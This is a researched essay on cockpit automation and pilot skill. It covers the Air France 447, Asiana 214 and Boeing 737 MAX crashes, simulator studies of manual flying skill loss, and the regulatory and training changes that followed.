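The flight director was particularly misleading because its guidance bars indicated a nose-up attitude while the stall warning sounded. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings disagreed and came back when two of them matched. By then the aircraft was climbing, and the bars returned in a mode that held a climb, at first of 6,000 feet per minute and later of 1,400. The BEA thought the bars probably influenced the pilot flying, but could not be sure that he followed them.

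He may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast. The failure messages gave a maximum speed but no minimum. As his probe cleared, the sudden rise in measured speed would have made the display show a false acceleration. He later said he had the impression of speed, and he cut the power to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes, which would be sensible responses to overspeed.

Startle alone does not explain why the Air France pilot kept pulling up for so long. It is a good explanation for the first few seconds, and the BEA said it played a major role. But in a similar incident in 2003, both pilots of a TAM A330 pulled up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The crew then pushed the nose down when the stall warnings sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

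The BEA also studied thirteen other cases of unreliable speed readings on A330s and A340s. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and no crew appears to have followed the official procedure. The stall warning sounded in nine, and crews in similar incidents often thought it was false. Other crews had therefore made several of the same mistakes as the Air France crew, but they had not made the same sustained climb, and all thirteen aircraft stayed within safe limits.

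### What changed after Air France 447

The BEA made 41 safety recommendations. It asked regulators to require practice in hand-flying and stall recovery at high altitude, to make training scenarios surprising, to set stricter criteria for choosing a relief captain, and to consider displaying the angle of attack. It also wanted a stall warning that worked at very low measured speeds, and flight director bars that would disappear or give suitable guidance during a stall warning.

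Some changes came quickly. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) banned the probe model fitted to Flight 447 from A330s and A340s and required at least two of the three probes to be a more ice-resistant make. Air France added simulator sessions on unreliable speed and high-altitude flight in alternate law. From March 2010, its relief captain had to sit in the left seat and monitor while the other co-pilot flew.

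The changes the BEA listed in July 2012 dealt mostly with probes, procedures and training. Its recommendations on the flight director and stall warning were new in that report, so there had been no time to act on them. According to Fear of Landing, high-altitude training for unreliable airspeed readings has since become standard, and Airbus has developed a backup system for when all three probes give bad data.

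### Asiana 214

Four years later, on 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The crew had lost track of their speed in clear weather, although their instruments were accurate. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* begins its account with the aircraft flying too high, an ordinary problem.

Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013* records that the airport's radio glidepath, which guides aircraft down to the runway, was out of service that summer. The crew was making a visual approach, judging the descent by the runway and a row of coloured lights beside it. A controller asked them to maintain 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. They managed the descent badly and reached that point well above the normal three-degree path.

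The next steps took away their automatic speed control:

1. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change. This mode climbs or descends towards the altitude set on the panel, and that altitude was above the aircraft, so the automation began a climb.
2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
3. The automatic throttle responded by changing to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed.
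4. He lowered the nose and descended more steeply. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD.

At 500 feet, where Asiana's rules required a stable approach, two of the most obvious signs looked good. The aircraft was only slightly high, and its speed had just reached the correct 137 knots. The Flight Safety Foundation called these signs deceptive, because the speed was falling rapidly and the aircraft was about to sink below its proper path. The engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700, either of which should have led the crew to abandon the landing.

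The crew continued the approach, and the runway lights turned from a mixture of white and red to all red, which means an aircraft is far too low. The crew recognised the low speed and height at about 200 feet but did not start a go-around until below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away in time. It hit the seawall at 106 knots, 31 knots below its proper approach speed.

Mode confusion and weak manual flying reinforced each other. The pilot controlled the descent poorly, which led him to select an unsuitable mode, and his attempt to correct it switched off the automatic speed control he was relying on. A crew watching the speed could have noticed it dropping and added power by hand. The same poorly flown approach would have been much less dangerous if the automatic throttle had still been holding the speed.

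### Explaining the Asiana crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause included the crew's mismanaged descent, the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, the crew's inadequate monitoring of speed and their late go-around. Unlike the BEA, it explicitly listed reliance on automation among the reasons for the poor monitoring. Acting chairman Christopher Hart said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014).

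Inadequate training is again the best-supported explanation. The NTSB found that the pilot flying had not been trained adequately in planning and flying visual approaches. It also found that neither Boeing's documentation nor Asiana's training adequately described the complexities of the automatic throttle and related systems. The board criticised the supervision provided by the pilot monitoring, who was an instructor.

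The findings do not show that the pilot had once flown such approaches well and then lost the ability. The crew missed the change to HOLD, and the NTSB said the system's complexity made such errors more likely. But the speed and descent rate readings and the runway lights were accurate, so poor displays explain less of this crash than of Flight 447.

Startle explains little about how the approach went wrong, because there was no sudden alarm and the speed fell gradually. It might have contributed to the delay after 200 feet, but the NTSB did not list it as a factor, citing instead fatigue, workload and the crew's expectations.

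Of the NTSB's 27 recommendations, 15 went to the FAA, four to Asiana and two to Boeing. The remaining six concerned airport firefighting or went to the city that runs the airport. This distribution is consistent with the NTSB's findings, in which it attributed much of the crash to factors outside the cockpit.

### Control returns when the crew knows least

The pilots of both aircraft had legal authority throughout. But control returned to them unexpectedly, and they needed to understand the aircraft's state immediately.

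On Flight 447, the failure that disconnected the autopilot also deprived the pilots of information they needed to fly in its place. The computers could not fly with contradictory speed readings, and the pilots had to take over with the same readings and no explanation. On Asiana 214, the automation stopped controlling speed without an alarm that the crew noticed. The pilots had the information they needed to control the speed themselves but did not know that they had to.

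A quick reaction would not have solved either problem. The Air France pilot took over almost at once, but his first movements made the situation worse. When the FAA set the three-second delay for its old autopilot tests, it assumed that a pilot who recognised a failure would know how to respond.

The BEA found that designers and regulators across the wider safety system had similarly assumed that a crew would stabilise the aircraft, diagnose the fault and then find the right procedure. But a crew that fails to stabilise the aircraft has less time and attention for diagnosis, so the later steps can fail too.

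Regulators had classed a total loss of speed information as "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The BEA concluded that the crew's behaviour in the accident did not match the assumptions behind that rating. EASA's test pilots reassessed the failure in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the rating. Their result is weak evidence of how an ordinary crew would react at night, because test pilots assessing a known failure are not surprised by it. French investigators had made much the same criticism of cockpit testing after the Strasbourg crash, almost two decades earlier.

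## Measuring the loss of flying skill and requiring practice, 2010 to 2026

The BEA could not tell whether the Air France co-pilots had lost a skill or never had it. Many pilots thought their own manual flying skills had declined, as Bainbridge had predicted, but there was little hard evidence until researchers began testing airline crews in simulators with the automation off.

### Recent practice and total experience

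Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 pilots from a mainly short-haul airline. He and three colleagues published the main results in a journal in 2010. The pilots flew a Boeing 737 simulator with one engine shut down and no autopilot, automatic throttle or flight director. They had to follow radio beams down toward a runway through cloud and a shifting crosswind, then climb away when the runway did not appear.

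An examiner judged that 78 per cent of the pilots flew to the standard the airline wanted and that 22 per cent were tolerable but weak. None had failed the licence check they took just before the experiment.

The pilots' total flying hours ranged from 500 to 17,900 and had no significant correlation with any measure of performance. But pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month made smaller control movements and held their speed more steadily on the approach. Poor speed control later caused the crash of Asiana 214. The correlation between recent practice and steady speed was 0.44 after allowing for total hours, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the remaining variation.

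Ebbatson tested each pilot only once, so the correlation does not prove that practice caused the better flying. Pilots have some choice in how often they hand-fly, and good ones may do it more. The participants were volunteers who reported their own recent approaches. Ebbatson also compared dozens of measures, so some of the weaker correlations could be due to chance.

Long-haul pilots get little practice even if they want more, because a long flight has only one landing and two or more pilots take turns at it. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from a European airline. The airline picked nearly all of them at random and put the test on their work schedules, so confident pilots could not select themselves. Seven of the captains (26 per cent)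 and two of the first officers (7 per cent) strayed further from the radio beams than a licence test allows.

The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a different aircraft. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) addressed the age difference by testing captains and first officers from both fleets, 126 pilots in all.

| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average total flying hours | Average landings in past 30 days |
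|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Fleet was the best predictor of accuracy, with long-haul pilots performing worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school. Age probably does not explain the gap, since the short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers.

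The type of aircraft could still explain some of the difference. The short-haul pilots flew an A320 simulator and the long-haul pilots an A340, which is more than four times as heavy, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike. Flying style may also matter. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) reanalysed the same flights and found that long-haul pilots left a small, steady sideways error uncorrected in 47 per cent of the segments measured, compared with 35 per cent for short-haul pilots.

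Haslbeck and Hoermann, like Ebbatson, compared different pilots at one time rather than following the same pilots over the years. Ebbatson suggested testing pilots repeatedly as they moved from older aircraft to highly automated ones, which would show any decline directly.

### Hand control and thinking

Following radio beams mostly tests hand-eye coordination, but manual flying also involves working out where the aircraft is, what comes next and whether the instruments are correct. In an experiment published in 1971, researchers trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

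Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and flight director off, but the group still mostly controlled the aircraft well without them. When hand-flying the descent towards the airport, the pilots missed 15 per cent of their assigned speeds and 10 per cent of their altitudes by a substantial margin, compared with 8 and 2 per cent on autopilot. With so few pilots, these differences were not statistically significant. The climb after an abandoned approach was harder, and in one of the two hand-flown conditions the pilots missed 38 per cent of their assigned speeds.

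The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management system and its map. Only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum height for the approach, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the approach. Nearly all could operate the radio equipment, but they made errors when they stopped consulting the chart and stopped working out what to do next.

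The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the automatic warnings. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong. But when one altimeter lagged, five did not check it against the working altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every speed reading was false, 15 of the 16 set off the stall warning, and half the group set it off at least four times. The Air France crew had faced a similar failure but, unlike these pilots, were not expecting a test.

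Casner and colleagues tested only sixteen volunteers and had no earlier scores to show that these pilots had got worse. The thinking tasks may also have been harder than the control tasks. None of the pilots had recently practised navigating by beacons alone, so their trouble with it is unsurprising. Their trouble with instrument failures is more worrying because any crew might have to deal with one.

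### What pilots think about while the automation flies

Pilots supervising the automation are supposed to check the flight management system's calculations, which could in principle keep these thinking skills fresh, but only if they follow along.

Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, put 18 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for a descent towards New York's JFK airport. Every two minutes an experimenter asked the pilot whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more broadly or something unrelated. This produced 144 answers.

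The automation did free pilots to think ahead. When the flight management system handled the descent, 56 per cent of their thoughts were about the wider flight, compared with 29 per cent when they set the descent targets themselves. Unrelated thoughts were about equally common in both conditions, at 18 and 21 per cent, but varied more with how well the flight was going. Pilots who were meeting their altitude and speed targets reported them 21 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for pilots who were missing their targets.

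The pilots chose their own level of automation, and some may not have wanted to admit to daydreaming. The autopilot was also flying at both levels. The 16-pilot study included hand-flying, and unrelated thoughts fell from 20 per cent on full automation to 7 per cent when pilots flew on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Inattention may have let their skills fade, but tired or less capable pilots might also be more likely to daydream and make mistakes.

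In *Vigilance impossible* (2015), Casner and Schooler then studied pilots' monitoring. When nothing interrupted the pilots, they reported unrelated thoughts up to half the time, according to UC Santa Barbara. Interruptions kept them busy but could also make them miss events.

### From encouragement to training requirements

The FAA had started to act before most of these results appeared. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a notice it sent to airlines that January, reported that an analysis of accidents, incidents and normal flights had found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA encouraged but did not require airlines to let pilots hand-fly when the workload was low, outside the high-altitude airspace where crews need the autopilot.

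That September the Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) sent the FAA 29 findings and 18 recommendations. Two joint government and industry bodies, PARC and CAST, had set up the group, which found that pilots were still confusing autopilot modes. Its 267-page report drew on worldwide accidents, incidents and normal flights, and on interviews with manufacturers, airlines and training organisations, according to NBAA (2014), a business aviation association. The FAA said the group found that a lack of practice had contributed to the decline of manual flying skills and recommended giving pilots opportunities to practise. The report's data covered far more flying than any simulator study, but accident and incident records rarely show how well a pilot flew years earlier.

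In 2016 the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General published an audit of how the FAA oversaw pilots' manual flying and monitoring skills. The auditors interviewed managers at nine of 81 airlines, according to Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016). They found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The agency had been encouraging pilots to practice hand flying for three years, but was poorly placed to find out how often they did. AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016) adds that the FAA lacked a sufficient process for assessing how well pilots monitored the automation. The audit did not test any pilots, so it is evidence about the FAA's oversight rather than about pilots' skill.

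By 2017 the FAA had added several hand-flown exercises to the training that airlines must provide. They included stall recovery and flying without reliable speed readings, both of which the Air France crew had needed. Hand-flying on ordinary flights remained voluntary. In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) the FAA suggested that crews sometimes hand-fly an entire departure or arrival, and perhaps a whole flight where the rules allow it. It advised airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they had scientific evidence for the number, and against blanket rules such as never hand-flying at night. It said the pilot in command should decide each time, after considering the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience.

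In November 2022 the FAA issued longer guidance on flightpath management, which covers how crews control and monitor the aircraft's path by hand and through automation. EASA, its European counterpart, was more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), it noted that the US guidance allowed for extensive hand-flying on normal flights, and said that airlines should carefully assess the conditions in which pilots may practise. Like the FAA's guidance, EASA's recommendations are not mandatory.

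Airline practice therefore still varies widely. According to EASA, some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines. Thirty per cent admitted they knew little about their pilots' manual proficiency. Respondents also said that pilots avoided hand-flying for fear of showing up in flight data monitoring, the system airlines use to spot unusual manoeuvres in recorded flights. The sample is small, but it suggests the gap the auditors found in 2016 persists at some airlines. EASA wants airlines to use the same monitoring to see whether hand-flying causes problems. This could make pilots more reluctant to hand-fly unless they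 trust how their airline will use the data.

### Whether counting practice secures skill

Under US law (14 CFR 121.439), an airline pilot may not serve on the crew of an aircraft type unless they have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type in the previous 90 days. Take-offs and landings in an approved simulator count.

On most of the Airbus flights in Barry's sample, pilots flew by hand for about four minutes, so three such flights would provide only about twelve minutes of hand-flying in three months. The rule does not require pilots to turn off the flight director, navigate without a map or diagnose a fault.

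The long-haul pilots in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study averaged 2.4 to 3.5 landings in 30 days. At that rate they would make seven to ten in 90 days, at least twice the US minimum. Yet they flew less accurately than colleagues who landed far more often. One of the Air France co-pilots had made nine landings in six months, which would also have met that minimum if they had been evenly spaced.

The United States requires much more time on the job from the operators of nuclear reactors. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, set out the rules:

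- To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter, which is 56 or 60 hours.
- An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift duties under supervision before resuming work.
- Every operator takes an operating test each year.
- Operators also practise specified abnormal events every year, in a simulator where necessary.

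An operator could work all the required shifts without anything going wrong. Those hours keep the operator familiar with the plant, but the annual test and the abnormal events better show readiness for an emergency. Airline pilots also have regular proficiency checks and simulator sessions, so neither profession relies on counting alone.

Gan and Gan argue that counting training hours does not show that the training worked. Casner and colleagues found some support for this. Pilots who said they practised interpreting puzzling instrument readings in their regular training coped no better with failed instruments than pilots who did not. The researchers suggested that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures without teaching pilots how to approach an unfamiliar one. They also thought hand-flying with the flight director on probably does little for instrument scanning, because the pilot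 only has to follow the guidance bars.

Periodic checks can miss weaknesses too. About a fifth of Ebbatson's pilots flew weakly soon after passing a licence check. The 57 pilots in the 2014 Haslbeck study had simulator sessions four times a year, but nine still flew outside the licence limits.

A minimum count is still worth having because it is easy to enforce and stops a pilot from going straight back to work after months away. But nobody has established how much practice is enough. Wang still lists how often pilots need to practice among the open questions for people who build and operate autopilots, and the FAA's advice against unproven quotas reflects the same uncertainty.

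### The case against more hand-flying

Practising on ordinary flights has its own risks. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to hand-fly an approach to Nottingham East Midlands airport in fairly good weather. They had not selected the right flight director mode, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend. They ended up slightly high, which they should have been able to correct, but the pilot could not stabilise the approach. The aircraft landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway, causing substantial damage. Investigators found the pilot's manual flying inadequate. Either more practice or leaving the automation on might have prevented the accident.

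Pilots told Ebbatson they were in a "catch 22". Switching the automation off raised their workload and might take them outside the airline's limits, but leaving it on would let their skills fade. The FAA and EASA both want crews to use automation when they are busy or when the airspace demands precise flying, so the safest conditions for practice are also the least like an emergency.

Simulators avoid the danger to passengers, and they are the only sensible place to rehearse stalls or false speed readings in an airliner. Casner and colleagues thought that computer-based simulators might help maintain navigation and fault diagnosis, the skills that seemed weakest. In the 2014 Haslbeck study, the long-haul captains' last two simulator sessions had concentrated on executive decisions, while the short-haul first officers had practised manual flying. Some of the gap between the two groups may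 therefore have come from their simulator training rather than their flights, which would suggest that simulator practice helps.

Sunjoo Advani, who presented the 2025 airline survey, argued that simulators are too forgiving to replace practice in the air. They do not fully reproduce real weather, traffic, fatigue and surprise, and he thinks pilots gain confidence mainly on real flights. This is an expert's judgement, and the survey did not test it.

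The simulator studies measured skill rather than accidents, so they cannot show whether more hand-flying would prevent more crashes than it caused. They suggest that the choice of exercise matters as much as the number of hours. Hand-flying in good weather with the flight director on mostly practises hand control, which seems to last fairly well. Pilots can practise some of the thinking skills at little added risk with the autopilot engaged, by working out the aircraft's position and next turn before looking at the computer's answer. Casner and colleagues recommended that airlines promote more active monitoring of this kind, but were unsure how far it could succeed, because people find it hard to keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

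## The Boeing 737 MAX and a system pilots had not been told about, 2016 to 2026

When the Boeing 737 MAX entered airline service in 2017, its flight control software included a function that could repeatedly push the nose down while a pilot was flying by hand. Neither the flight manual nor the training course explained it, so pilots could not train for it. The function played a central part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

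### How MCAS worked

The MAX is a version of the older 737 with larger engines in redesigned housings. Early in the design, Boeing found that the new engines and housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying fairly fast at a high angle of attack. It adjusted the aircraft's shape and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, which the board issued in September 2019 while both crash investigations were still open, explains how the original version worked:

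1. MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted.
2. It took a reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and compared it with a threshold that depended on speed.
3. If the reading was above the threshold, MCAS tilted the tail to lower the nose. When the reading dropped, it moved the tail back.
4. A pilot could stop or reverse this movement with the trim switches on the control wheel.
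5. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS tilted the tail again.

The last step made sense if the aircraft really was close to a stall. But if the sensor was stuck on a false high reading, nothing the pilot did could lower it, and MCAS kept activating. Each activation also moved the tail from wherever the pilot had left it, so the limit on a single activation did not limit the total movement.

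Boeing raised that limit during development. The first version worked only at higher speeds and under a high load factor, and it could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds to improve handling near a stall. The tail has less effect at low speed, so the new version could move it by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The new version also no longer required a high load factor, so a single sensor could trigger it.

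Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator sessions, which would have made the aircraft more expensive to adopt. The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decided how much training these pilots needed, believed that MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and left it out of its training report. Manuals and courses left it out too. In messages from 2016, a Boeing test pilot described MCAS as "running rampant" in a simulator, according to The Phnom Penh Post. Prosecutors later alleged that two Boeing employees had deliberately misled the FAA about changes to the system.

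Boeing's safety argument also gave it a reason to think pilots could do without information about MCAS, because it expected them to treat any MCAS fault as an emergency they already knew.

### How the pilot became the backup

That emergency was a runaway stabiliser, in which the horizontal tail keeps moving without being commanded. The pilot holds the control column firmly, switches off the autopilot and automatic throttle, and sets two cut-out switches that disconnect the electric trim motor. The crew then trims the tail by turning a wheel by hand.

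Boeing assessed how dangerous an MCAS fault would be by putting pilots in an engineering simulator and moving the tail as far and as fast as MCAS could. It assumed that a pilot would readily recognise the movement, could counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill or strength, and would immediately trim away the extra force on the column. It also assumed that trained crews would follow memorised procedures. It therefore classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". Boeing repeated the assessment after extending MCAS to low speeds and kept the same rating.

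The rating determined how reliable the equipment had to be. A "major" failure was allowed to be 10,000 times as frequent as a catastrophic one and could result from a single fault. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would fail to recover, an MCAS fault would have been rated catastrophic, and the rules would not have allowed one bad sensor to trigger it. Boeing therefore relied on the pilot's expected response in place of a second sensor.

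The simulator tests left out most of what a real sensor fault would do. Boeing simulated the tail's movement but did not feed a false angle of attack into the aircraft's other systems. The test pilots therefore did not face a stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, or messages that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that neither the tests nor the written safety analysis considered how these alerts together might affect a pilot's choice of procedure.

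Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and FAA guidance allowed it to. In that guidance, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would take "immediate action" to remove the extra control force, whereas its old autopilot tests had allowed for a short delay. A joint study by the FAA and industry had concluded in 2002 that nobody had a method for estimating how likely crews were to make errors with a particular design, and that the process for checking assumptions about crew responses needed improvement.

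### Lion Air 610 and the flight before it

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not detect the error.

On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker started at take-off and did not stop. When the flaps retracted, MCAS began to push the nose down. The crew countered several activations before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the electric trim with the cut-out switches, then turned it back on, and the problem returned almost immediately. He turned the electric trim off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat gave them some help.

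After landing, the captain reported disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cut-out switches. The Indonesian investigators listed these omissions as a contributing factor because they left the mechanics in Jakarta and the next crew without useful information (list reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives).

Flight 610 took off the following morning with the same fault. The captain flew while the first officer looked for a checklist and talked to controllers, who kept assigning new headings. The first officer began reading the unreliable-speed procedure nearly four minutes after the captain first asked for it. The procedure was appropriate for the false speed readings but did not deal with the trim.

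At one point the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS, although they had no way of knowing that. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS resumed. Over the next six minutes it pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered each activation with his trim switches and kept the tail's trim setting between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, where a lower number means more nose-down.

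Then he asked the first officer to take over. Flight recorder data for the minute that followed show how quickly shorter trim inputs let the tail run away:

| Seconds after the first officer took control | Automatic nose-down trim | Tail setting afterwards (5.4 at the start) | Pull on his column | His nose-up trim in reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | Not given | 1 second |
| 21 | About 3 seconds | 2.9 | 65 pounds | 5 seconds, in two presses |
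| 33 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds | 2 seconds |
| 49 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds | 2 seconds |

By then the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The first officer had spent most of the flight on the radio and the checklists, so nobody knows whether he had realised how much the captain was trimming.

Euronews (2019) reported that the Indonesian investigators blamed design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. Their list of contributing factors also includes weaknesses in the crew's manual handling, use of checklists and communication, all of which had appeared earlier in the pilots' training. But when their chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, presented the report, he said the Lion Air staff had done their jobs with the information they had, and that everything traced back to the manufacturer and the approval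 of MCAS.

### Ethiopian 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that expanded the runaway stabiliser procedure in the MAX flight manual. The FAA explained that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and told pilots to set the stabiliser trim switches to cut-out and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019, just after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa, its left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. The captain's stick shaker started, and the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain reversed part of that movement. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and he reversed all of the second movement but not the rest of the first.

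The pilots discussed the cut-out switches and, according to the recorder data, used them. This stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric trim that the captain had been using to counter it. The tail was still set nose-down, so the crew had to keep pulling on their columns to stay level. They could now trim only with the hand wheel, but the first officer tried it and said it was not working.

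SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records that the engines stayed at take-off power throughout. The aircraft kept accelerating, so the air loads on the tail increased and made the trim wheel harder to turn. About 32 seconds before impact, the captain's electric trim briefly worked again, so someone had probably switched it back on. The crew made two very short nose-up inputs. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again and the aircraft pitched into a dive. All 157 people on board died.

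### Where the investigators disagreed

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) names repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the single probable cause of the crash. According to the report, a false angle-of-attack reading triggered the commands, which put the aircraft into an unrecoverable dive. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* quotes this finding.

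The NTSB took part in the investigation because the aircraft was American-made. It accepted that MCAS had started the emergency but disputed that MCAS alone had made the aircraft unrecoverable. It wanted the crew's handling of it listed as a cause too. The French BEA, which had extracted the flight recorder data, also objected that the report neglected crew performance. Both agencies complained that the Ethiopian bureau had broken international rules by leaving their comments out of its report, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*.

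They also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian bureau blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB (2023) thought a bird had probably knocked off the sensor's vane. The NTSB added that Boeing had sent operators information about MCAS four months before the crash.

National interests complicate this dispute. The airline is state-owned, and the NTSB comes from the country that built and certified the aircraft. But the BEA reached a similar view of the crew from the recordings, and Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* treats both the design errors and the missing analysis of the pilots as serious. The recorder data support that position. MCAS created the emergency, and leaving the engines at take-off power made it worse. It is harder to determine whether a typical crew would have done better, and an investigation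 that ignored the crew could not help answer that question.

### Did the crews cede too much authority?

John Zimmerman, a pilot writing in Air Facts (2023), used the two crashes as a lesson for people who work with AI. He wrote that both were "the result of pilots ceding too much authority to the automation", and that the crews had forgotten that they needed to know how to turn the computer off.

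The first part of this does not fit the flights. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off, so both crews were flying by hand each time it moved the tail. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times. The Ethiopian crew tried to keep the autopilot engaged early on, which is the closest either crew came to handing over control, but MCAS could not have activated if the autopilot had stayed on.

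The Lion Air crew had switches that would have stopped MCAS, and the previous day's crew had used them. This is the best evidence for the second part of Zimmerman's claim. But the previous crew had a third pilot with them, and they still needed several activations and a brief experiment with the switches to work out what was happening. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, did not match Boeing's assumptions. One crew out of three eventually finding the answer is not enough to support a safety case that assumes every crew will respond immediately.

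The Ethiopian crew apparently did turn the computer off, but the switches also disabled their own electric trim while the tail was badly out of position. To use the switches well, the pilots needed to know to trim the nose back up first and to keep the speed down. Telling pilots to turn the computer off is good advice only if they know what else the switches disable.

The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit gave nearly the opposite account in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling on the criminal case against Boeing. It said that pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS caused the crashes. That describes Lion Air well but is less complete for Ethiopian, because the FAA's directive and Boeing's message had gone out before that crash. Still, reading a new paragraph in a manual is very different from practicing in a simulator, and nobody had shown that reading it would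 prepare a crew to diagnose the fault while the control column shook and the instruments disagreed.

The captains of both aircraft had full legal authority to override MCAS. The Lion Air captain did not know the system existed, so that authority was of little use to him. The Ethiopian captain had access to a description of it, but he also needed to understand how the system failed and what state the aircraft would be in once he disabled it. Weak crew performance contributed to both accidents, but deference to the automation did not cause the pilots to lose control.

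### The redesign and the new rules

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS so that it would activate only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading. An FAA official told Congress that a difference of 5.5 degrees or more between the sensors would disable MCAS (Shepardson, 2019). Boeing also limited how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, so that a pilot could always overcome it with the control column. Pilots now had to complete simulator training that covered MCAS.

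These changes gave the pilot more information, and less to do if a sensor failed. The original design relied on the crew to notice the fault and act. With the new design, a false reading from a single sensor should normally have no effect on the tail.

The NTSB also wanted to fix the method of assessment, which manufacturers were still using for other aircraft. In 2019 it made seven recommendations to the FAA. Where manufacturers had assumed that pilots would respond to a failure immediately and correctly, the NTSB wanted them to consider every alert that might accompany the failure, and to change the design, procedures or training if pilots might respond differently. This recommendation covered the MAX and all other US-certified airliners, and the FAA was to tell foreign regulators about the problem. The NTSB also wanted tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and warning systems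 that would show a crew which action to take first. It compared the confusing alerts on the two MAX flights with those on Air France 447. It emphasised that it was criticising the assumptions and had not analysed the accident pilots' actions.

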